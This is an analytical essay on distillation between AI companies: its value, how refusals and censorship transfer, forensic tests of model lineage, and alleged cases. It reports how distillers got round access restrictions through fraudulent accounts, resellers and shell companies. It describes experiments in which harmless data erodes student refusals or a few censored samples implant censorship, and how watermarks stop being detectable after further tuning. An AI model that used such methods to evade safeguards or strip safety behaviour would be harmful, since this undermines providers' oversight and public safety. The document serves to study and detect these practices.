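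Lambert's main reason for doubt is the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to make its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes up most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that distillation matters most earlier, when a developer first shows the model how to reason or moves into a new field such as advanced physics. A lot of filtering and reinforcement learning follows. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) similarly calls frontier data a fantastic starting point for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

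According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says there is no reason to expect laboratories with less computing power to discover new methods faster than those with more. That makes some form of imitation likely, but the performance gap doesn't show whether a developer trained on Claude's outputs, since developers can also imitate by reading published papers.

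The White House took a middle position in a memorandum of April 2026, which Lebovic (2026) quotes in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. The memorandum says that models from unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance but can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic replies that this is no longer consistently true, and gives GLM 5.1's cybersecurity abilities as an example. The chemistry result above also shows that a student can outperform its teacher in a narrow field. Neither example shows how well the student would have done without the teacher.

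CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit of distillation directly would require training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, also concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from outside.

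The two sides disagree partly about whether to compare the teacher's contribution with the model's improvement or with its final score. Model S gained 15 points from firm A's teacher, which was half of its improvement but about a fifth of its final score of 70. The teacher's role will therefore seem large to someone who cares about the last stage of training and modest to someone who cares about the whole model. Lambert describes distillation as a useful aid that helps most when a developer enters a new field. On the public evidence, this seems more plausible than the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation. CNAS could still be right that the aid is worth denying to a rival.

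### Why skill can arrive without refusals

Refusals need separate treatment because the teacher's ordinary answers rarely include them. Suppose firm B asks A's teacher a million questions about mathematics and programming. The teacher answers nearly all of them, and B's filters remove the few refusals as failed answers. The text loss then trains the student to reproduce helpful replies, and the data doesn't show which requests the teacher would have refused. If B's base model has never learned to refuse, this training makes it better at mathematics but no more cautious.

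A student model that already refuses harmful requests can become less likely to refuse them, even when every training example is harmless. All the examples train it to start answering, and a refusal often depends on the first few words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found that whether it refused depended largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards a refusal more gradually. The paper suggests that the distilled student may have learned the form of deliberation without its full function, but it did not test this explanation.

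Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the loss directly. They distilled three small models that their makers had already trained to refuse, each from a larger model of the same family, on 15,000 harmless instructions. As a control, they also trained on the same instructions and reference answers without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with on two standard tests. The last column subtracts the control's rate.

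| Student and test | Before training | Control, no teacher | Distilled | Teacher's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | +2.2 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | +17.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | −1.8 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | +6.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | −1.1 |

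All three students became less safe on both tests, and Budathoki and colleagues conclude that distillation generally erodes safety. But in three of the six rows, the control student, which was trained further without a teacher, lost at least as many refusals, so further training itself caused the loss. The teacher clearly increased the loss only on HarmBench, for Llama and, to a lesser degree, Gemma. The distilled students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities as well as from text.

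The effect on refusals depended on formatting. The figures above are for training with the special markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's in a chat model's input. Without them, distillation raised Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench only from 16.0% to 19.2%, though it also improved the student's general performance less. The large losses occurred only when teacher and student used the same format, so the cause seems more complicated than Budathoki and colleagues' explanation, which attributes most of the damage to the markers on the student's side. When Gemma used the markers and its teacher didn't, learning from the teacher protected the student's refusals. Gemma then complied with 18.3% of the harmful requests, compared with 53.2% for the control that had the markers and no teacher.

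A stable overall refusal rate can also hide changes in which questions a model refuses. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes tests in which small models could decline to answer questions that invite a stereotype. Further training barely changed the share of questions the models declined, but it changed which ones they declined. The models gave stereotyped answers to previously declined questions many times more often than chance variation would explain, and more so after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning. Almost as many previously declined questions got answers that contradicted the stereotype.

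Distilled models do better on some other behaviours and worse on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares average results for distilled reasoning models and ordinary instruction-trained models. Given harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotyped content 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-trained models. They declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, so they usually answered when they should have said they didn't know. Yet they refused too many harmless ethics questions. They protected private information better, leaking it 49.7% of the time in one kind of attack, compared with 96.5% for the other models. Averages like these cannot separate the teachers' influence from the effects of the extra training.

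### Teaching refusals on purpose

A developer who wants the student to refuse can put refusals in the data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 became 25.3% safer after training on safety examples from Qwen3-8B. But its reasoning got noticeably worse, as happened whenever the safety data came from another model family. The paper's method avoids this by having the student write its own refusals.

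A student model doesn't have to inherit its teacher's excesses. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher that researchers had steered so strongly towards caution that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. They used it to make four students safer without passing on this tendency. This required controlling the teacher's internal activity, which a company buying answers through an API can't do.

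*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) found that teachers with artificially weakened refusals passed the weakness to their students through harmless data. This is an example of the hidden transfer discussed in the previous section.

The claim that distillation "strips away" safeguards is therefore usually misleading. A teacher's safeguards do not pass to the student unless someone copies them into the dataset, and almost any further training may weaken the student's own. But the concern raised in Just Security still applies, that capable students without guardrails could help people attempt cyberattacks or build weapons. A developer who collects only useful answers and adds no safety training could well produce such a student.

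### Political censorship

Censorship is convenient to trace because some Chinese models avoid questions that most other models answer. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three comparison models did not flag as harmful. Nearly half came from Reddit and nearly half from Twitter. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused.

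Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or about 15 to 30 prompts. The rate was very low whether the model was built on Qwen, a Chinese base, or Llama, an American one. Most of the censored prompts concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, and they think a few censored samples may have entered the training data by accident.

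To test whether censored samples would also have this effect, they added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 worked examples mentioned above, then tested the student on 200 other questions about Taiwan. Adding ten, about 1% of the dataset, made the student censor 82% of its answers, and adding thirty made it censor 95.5%. When they replaced the ten censored answers with one fixed sentence of refusal, the rate was 98.5%.

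The student with thirty additions scored 81.2% on MATH 500, against 84.6% for the student with none, and did slightly better on the science questions. A developer looking only at such scores could easily miss the change. As side effects, the student also censored more answers on other Chinese political topics and increasingly skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

Fortune (2026) reports a related experiment without a teacher model, in which researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model had called China an autocracy, and the retrained one described it as democratic. A model's stated political views seem to reflect the text it was trained on, whether a person or a model wrote it.

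CTGT's finance study tested whether censorship could pass through data that never touched on politics. The company checked the training material, which included 1,574 generated source problems, and found nothing on sensitive Chinese subjects. It then asked the teacher and student models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere. For example, the Great Leap Forward was paired with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. The pairing helps distinguish a specific reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities.

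Four AI models from different companies scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts, and their scores closely matched people's scores on a sample of 96 answers. The table shows the evasiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, that Penligent reports for each tested model.

| Model | Chinese topics | Matched topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
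| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| Student with its own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| Student with DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student that DeepSeek taught was, if anything, slightly franker about China than the self-taught one. Gorlla writes that every student stayed within one point of its base, but in these figures the DeepSeek-taught student moved by 1.82 points. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the student moved away from its teacher. In an example from Semafor, the DeepSeek model was asked about detention camps for Uyghurs and said there was no evidence of them, while the distilled model said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps.

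Readers of Gorlla's post objected that nobody should expect distillation on finance tasks to pass on censorship. Gorlla replied that companies usually distil for narrow jobs like this one, and that data are useful even when they confirm expectations. That is fair, and the research on hidden traits gave a reason to check. But the teacher and student started from unrelated weights, and the same research predicts little or no transfer in that case. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a Chinese base model.

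The study is also weak evidence that a student can absorb a lot of skill without the censorship, because the teacher passed on so little of anything. DeepSeek supplied only short hints, and the finance scores show that these helped the student hardly more than its own hints did. DeepSeek's own distilled models are better evidence, since they trained on hundreds of thousands of samples and became much more capable.

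CTGT tested one pair of models and did not examine general safety behaviour. Semafor nevertheless concludes in its commentary that if censorship is so easy to remove, other guardrails must be too. The experiments on refusals give this some support, because neither censorship nor caution shows up in answers to harmless questions.

### What passes on, by type of behaviour

| Behaviour | How reliably it passes on | Conditions | Evidence |
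|---|---|---|---|
| Style and length of answers | Usually | Nearly every training example shows them | Gudibande and colleagues; *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* |
| Skill in the subject of the data | Often, but sometimes little beyond what self-training gives | A capable base model and reasoning that suits it | Good for mathematics and science, from Naseh and colleagues and others; thin for agent tasks |
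| Skill in other subjects | Weakly | Depends mainly on the student's pre-training | Gudibande and colleagues, on models from 2023 |
| Refusals, when the data are harmless | Unreliably; the student's existing refusals often weaken | Further training can cause the loss without a teacher; format matters | Budathoki and colleagues, with a control, on three small students |
| Refusals, when the data include them | Well, sometimes at a cost to reasoning | Works best with safety data suited to the student | *SafeSteer* and *ThinkSafe* |
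| Stereotypes and privacy | In mixed directions | Unclear | *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, from averages across models |
| Political censorship, absent from the data | Hardly at all | Not yet tested between closely related models with a control | Naseh and colleagues on six students; CTGT on one pair of models |
| Political censorship, present in the data | Very strongly | About 1% of a small dataset was enough | Naseh and colleagues, on one topic and one base model |

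## Forensic tests of a released model's lineage

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which model was the teacher. An outside investigator usually has only a finished model and a suspicion about where it came from. Several kinds of test can help, but they differ in the access they require and the conclusions they support.

| Kind of test | What the investigator needs | What a match supports |
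|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights, including independence tests | Both models' weights | The models share a starting point |
| Comparing behaviour | The student's answers, and often its token probabilities or internal activity | The models resemble each other, for whatever reason |
| Finding a watermark | The teacher's secret key and many answers from the student | The student trained on marked text |
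| Detecting distillation | Candidate teachers to query, and the student's weights or token probabilities | The student resembles this teacher more than the other candidates |

### Shared weights

A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's weights, so an investigator who has both files can compare them. To interpret the comparison, the investigator needs to know how similar two unrelated models would look. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a symmetry. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, and swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, while models that started from separate random weights share an order only by chance.

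In the simplest version of the test, the investigator shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the real order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the models are unrelated, the real order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating all 999 shuffled ones. The investigator can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance, whatever data the models trained on.

Zhu and colleagues tried such tests on 21 models of the same design, 12 of them fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. They found all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs. One model still matched after training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. A thief could defeat the test by shuffling a stolen model's units, so they built a second test that lines the units up first. The second test has no exact guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs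 looked like chance.

Under their definition, a distilled model is independent of its teacher, because only the starting weights count. A test comparing Model S with firm A's teacher should find no link, since firm B pre-trained its own base. The same test should find a link between B's base and the version that firm C sells.

Other methods condense the weights into a short fingerprint. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fingerprint separates related from unrelated models and survives tuning and pruning. But *FNF* (2026) reports that a common similarity measure gives high scores to clearly unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) describes how an accuser could fake a match. Specially chosen inputs made an existing fingerprinting method show a Qwen model as a relative of Llama 2, without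 any change to either model. If the accuser runs the test, the accused needs to see the inputs and repeat the test with different ones.

### Similar behaviour

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models represent refusal internally. The method matched all 76 modified models in its test to the correct family out of six. Eight independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01. But the method always picks the closest of the six families, so the perfect score doesn't show how often it would misassign a model from a seventh.

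Most companies don't let outsiders see a closed model's internal activity. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests that can work without that access, using only text from the suspect model and the original developer's training data. Developers rarely disclose that data, and the tests also require either a large amount of the suspect model's text or retraining several models.

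### Watermarks that survive training

The owner of a teacher model can prepare for a later investigation by watermarking the model's answers. A model often has a choice between words that would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and a random number decides which it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark computes this number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage matches it. Anthropic says it is adding the watermark to comply with EU rules on marking AI-generated text. Code and exact facts leave few free choices, so they carry less of the watermark. This is a limitation because distillers often want code.

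A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same slight preferences. *TextSeal* (2026) found that watermarks in a teacher's reasoning passed reliably to students. Its test fed the students their original training text, which an outsider rarely has. The test in *Watermark Basins*, a Meta study by Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), needed only the student's answers, the watermark key and access to the teacher.

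The method uses a small, separate "probe" model. It calculates how the probe's weights would have to change to make the student's answers more probable, then does the same for text the teacher writes under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions of change that ordinary models have in common, it checks which key's direction is closest to the student's. If the student never saw the marked text, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

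For each watermark setting, researchers distilled 1,200 student models on mathematics, using 24 model designs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older detector found 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the missed students had failed to learn the mathematics.

The method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers carried the mark. It also depended on testing the student model in the subject it was trained on, because students distilled on mathematics showed almost no trace of the watermark in ordinary chat. The mark was still detectable after reinforcement learning, but further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to about chance. C's final tuning might therefore hide the mark in Model S even if A had watermarked every answer it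 sold to B.

A mark can also reach a student that was never trained on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, and the pattern of scores left a detectable trace in the student.

### Tests for distillation itself

In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher without a watermark or any training data. Their three-step method assumes that the investigator has the student's weights and can query several candidate teachers.

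1. **Make inputs.** For image classifiers, they train a generator to produce artificial images that the student classifies confidently and that resemble its training data, judging by statistics stored in its layers. For models that draw pictures, they simply use an empty prompt.
2. **Compare outputs.** They give the inputs to the student and every candidate teacher, and score each candidate by how closely its outputs match the student's. One version of the score is the average of $1/(D+\epsilon)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
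3. **Decide.** They name the candidate with the highest score. For a yes-or-no answer about one candidate, they use a statistical test of whether the two models' outputs are related.

For example, suppose the student gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Candidate X gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and candidate Y gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both candidates agree with the student about the most likely label, but only X ranks the other two in the same order as the student. As a result, $D$ is 0.027 for X and 0.137 for Y, so X scores about 37 and Y about 7, which makes X the more likely teacher.

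With 100 artificial images, this score identified the right teacher among four candidates 87% of the time on a small image dataset, and among three candidates 75% of the time on a larger one. For ten public image generators, a similar comparison was always right when it used at least 50 pictures.

The yes-or-no version is closer to what a court would need. Shi and colleagues tested it on 30 pairs of image generators, 10 true and 20 false, and reached at most 86% accuracy. Always answering "no" would have scored 67%. They don't report detections and false alarms separately, but their averages imply that the test identified about 8 of the 10 true pairs and wrongly flagged 2 or 3 of the 20 false ones.

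The experiments did not include language models. They also showed that the method can fail when matching the teacher counts for less than half of the student's training loss. Such a student may look no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model of the same design.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a test for language models. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. They measure how well the student predicts each candidate teacher's text, and compare this with an earlier version of the student:

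$$\text{score}(T) = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(y_T) - \ell_{\text{student}}(y_T).$$

Here $y_T$ is text from candidate $T$, and $\ell$ is the average loss per token. Suppose the loss on X's text fell from 1.20 to 0.90, while the loss on Y's fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The student predicts Y's text better, but that text was easier to predict from the start. X scores 0.30 and Y scores 0.05, so X is more likely to be the teacher. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for easy text in a similar way, using unrelated models for comparison.

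Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that improved. When the true teacher was among four candidates, they identified it every time. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder, and they detected the teacher for only 13 of the 19 students. They raised no false alarms when they removed the true teacher from the list, but they raised 5 in 19 when they set the detection threshold without using any of that teacher's students. They also tested seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1, and detected six with no false alarms.

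The test relies heavily on written-out reasoning. With only R1's final answers, the test no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. It would therefore be much weaker for teachers such as Claude, whose full reasoning is hidden from customers.

### NVIDIA's models and Alibaba's

Investigators can also check whether a model's lineage matches its publisher's account. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) reports such a check for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a Nemotron model has a Chinese base just from knowing that its publisher is American.

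Cisco, a network equipment company, and VAIL, which fingerprints models, ran the study. Cisco's method combines five measurements of the weights. VAIL's method runs fixed text through a model and summarises how the model turns it into token scores. For each Nemotron model, each company listed the most similar models in a catalogue (15 of 184 for Cisco, 100 of 1,159 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models.

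| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods reproduced the order that the documentation predicts. In 100,000 shuffles of the labels, at most one in either catalogue produced an order as clear. The models built on NVIDIA's own weights had an excess of Qwen neighbours when compared by behaviour but not when compared by weights. The difference might come from NVIDIA's use of Qwen models to generate training data, or from the make-up of the two catalogues.

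These are group averages, and the study gives no detection or false-positive rate for a single model. Measured by weights, individual Qwen-based models and models built on NVIDIA's own weights both had Qwen shares of 7% to 33%, so an investigator couldn't tell from such a figure which base a particular model had. The evidence that country doesn't predict lineage comes mainly from NVIDIA's disclosures, which the fingerprints support.

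Cisco concludes that country labels are a poor guide to security risk and that companies should examine a model's lineage before using it. Cisco sells AI security products and publishes the fingerprinting kit used in the study, so it benefits if customers accept this advice.

### What can mislead an investigator

If a model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT, that is weak evidence of distillation. Chat transcripts are common on the web, so a model can learn another model's name from ordinary pre-training data. A few examples may be enough, as they were for censorship in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues. A developer who did distil can also delete the teacher's name from the data.

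Even a reliable match doesn't show how the teacher's text reached the student. Researchers publish large sets of R1's answers, for instance, and a developer can train on those without querying R1. Two developers that use the same public set may produce similar models, although neither learned from the other. Watermarked text picked up by chance from the web is less likely to trigger Meta's test, which fails when such text makes up only a small share of the training data.

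When a model may have been trained on the outputs of several others, the most similar candidate may not be its source. In Rawat and colleagues' test of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the highest-ranked candidates were DeepSeek's R1 and an early Qwen reasoning model. But both may have been trained on outputs from OpenAI's o1, and GPT-OSS may have been too. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison and call the result highly uncertain. They also don't know which model their test would identify if one model wrote the training answers and another paraphrased them.

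The strength of a match also doesn't measure how much the teacher contributed. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples, while Meta's method could miss a student that gained a lot from marked answers making up 10% of its data. An independence test can establish shared weights, and a watermark can establish exposure to a teacher's outputs, but measuring the teacher's contribution requires a control like the one B trained for Model S.

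### How far to trust a positive result

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common distillation is among the models tested. Suppose 10% of models learned from a given teacher, and a test detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 distilled ones and 45 of the other 900. The chance that a flagged model really is distilled is

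$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.09}{0.135} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

So one positive result in three is wrong, even though the test wrongly flags only 5% of the models that weren't distilled. The next table repeats the calculation with other figures, including some from the studies above.

| Detection rate and false-positive rate | Share of models distilled from the teacher | Chance that a positive result is right |
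|---|---|---|
| 90% and 5% | 10% | 67% |
| 90% and 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 79% and 0.1% (Meta's test, one-token setting) | 10% | 99% |
| 68% and 26% (Rawat and colleagues, teacher not used in setting the threshold) | 10% | 22% |

The last row is based on only 19 students. Rawat and colleagues got zero false alarms in 19 with familiar teachers, but even that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

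If 10% of models are distilled, a test that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 45 false positives among 1,000 models. A regulator that penalised every developer it flagged would punish those 45 innocent ones. It could more reasonably use a positive result as grounds for demanding training records. A negative result is more informative here, because it lowers the chance of distillation from 10% to about 1%.

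A model that reaches court is usually already under suspicion, perhaps because of a provider's account logs. If that evidence puts the chance of distillation at 50%, a positive test result raises it to 95%. Whether that is enough depends on the burden of proof. Repeating the test may add little, because a false match caused by a shared dataset will probably recur. An expert witness should therefore give the false-positive rate for models trained on similar public data, not just for unrelated models.

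### Developers' records

Records can settle questions about a model's lineage that forensic tests can't. The Cisco and VAIL study describes a "model bill of materials", which would list a model's base weights, major datasets, teachers and anyone who can still update it. Cisco's standard for declaring one model derived from another requires official documentation, verification of the weights files or an authoritative outside analysis, and statistical similarity alone is not enough.

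A record should list base weights and teachers separately, because people define lineage differently. Zhu and colleagues count only shared starting weights. Cisco's definition also includes formal distillation, but not training on another model's synthetic data alone. A record that only calls a model "independent" could therefore be correct under one definition but not the other.

Developers can also leave things out or make honest mistakes, like the mislabelled Pythia models that Tang and colleagues found, so tests are useful for checking their records. If B claims to have pre-trained Model S's base from scratch, an auditor with confidential access to the weights can compare it with published models. B can also supply the base as it was before distillation, which Rawat and colleagues' method needs and an outsider may not have. B's invoice would show that it bought a million answers from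 A, and its training logs would show how many it used. Only B has the control's score, which an auditor needs to work out A's contribution.

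## What is known about actual cases of distillation between companies

Companies rarely publish the records that would show whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, so public knowledge of real cases comes mostly from testimony, research papers, account logs and government statements. The most reliable evidence is a company's own admission, since it has little reason to invent one. Logs kept by the original model's owner can show that somebody collected its answers, but usually not what they did with them. Government accusations are hard to check without the underlying evidence, and guesses based on a model's release date or style are even weaker evidence.

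### Admissions and disclosures

Elon Musk made the best-known admission of distillation on April 30, 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, as Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this, then said "Partly" when the lawyer asked if that meant yes.

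Musk's answer is credible because it was awkward for him, though he also had a reason to present the practice as universal. It doesn't establish which xAI model was trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, or to what extent. Musk added that it is standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own, but checking a model against a rival isn't distillation unless the results are used to train it.

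Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's American start-up, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company disclosed that it pre-trained Inkling itself on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on data generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka relays this account in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* and adds that most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports Kimi's role.

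A customer who read only the official documentation could miss that Kimi K2.5 was one of Inkling's teachers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists data that the company "synthetically generated or augmented" but names no teacher, and the company's general *Training Data Documentation* is no more specific. The card does show that the two models are almost level on GPQA Diamond's science questions, at 87.2% for Inkling and 87.9% for Kimi. But on FORTRESS, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0% and Kimi 54.1%. The comparison is rough because Kimi was only one of several teachers, but Inkling clearly did not end up with Kimi's level of resistance to harmful requests.

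The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Thinking Machines' model Inkling shows how American companies depend on Chinese models for training. Thinking Machines could lawfully train on Kimi's answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. Sequoia wants American laboratories to sell training rights, which would help the kind of young company that venture capitalists fund. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, then Inkling may have been trained indirectly on Claude's answers too. Thinking Machines could list every model it trained on in a lineage record and still leave Claude out.

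Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, did not disclose that its model Composer 2 was built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 until outside developers found the label "kimi-k2p5-rl" in Composer 2's responses. A co-founder then confirmed it. Strictly, this was fine-tuning, because Cursor started from Kimi's published weights, though Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) presents it as an American company distilling a Chinese model. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

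### Research papers and official documents

Chinese researchers have also described distillation openly in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, with the results appearing in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Three of the papers show what the practice looks like:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
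- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model to produce such plans.

These papers are good evidence because the researchers volunteered the details and named the teacher models. But they cover only particular experiments, and a paper by Alibaba staff doesn't show that Alibaba used the same data in its flagship models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

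The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, and eight agencies included support for it in a manufacturing policy in January 2026. But the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models, and a Chinese manufacturer could follow the policy by distilling a large Qwen model into a small one.

Reuters also reported disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data. All three spoke anonymously, and each had an interest in promoting their own account.

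### Account logs

The largest allegations are based on the American companies' logs of their customers' requests. OpenAI presented its case in a February 2026 memo to a House committee on China. In written testimony to that committee, Mahmood quotes the memo's allegation that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. Just Security reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

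Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges discussed earlier to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought help with coding and tool use, while DeepSeek sought reasoning. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

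Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The MiniMax evidence is the most striking because Anthropic was watching before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but they don't usually send prompts that are so repetitive and so concentrated on a few skills.

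Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, Claude's outputs helped to teach those models censorship, which Claude does not do itself. DeepSeek would have chosen that behavior, and nobody could have predicted it by testing Claude.

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them, over periods of different lengths. The last column, calculated here, makes the counts easier to compare.

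| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

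The other two companies got some of their data in other ways. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

### From collected answers to a finished model

Some of the exchanges in these counts may not have been training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In most of its requests over one ten-day period, Zhipu asked Claude to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant to help build the software it uses to develop its own models.

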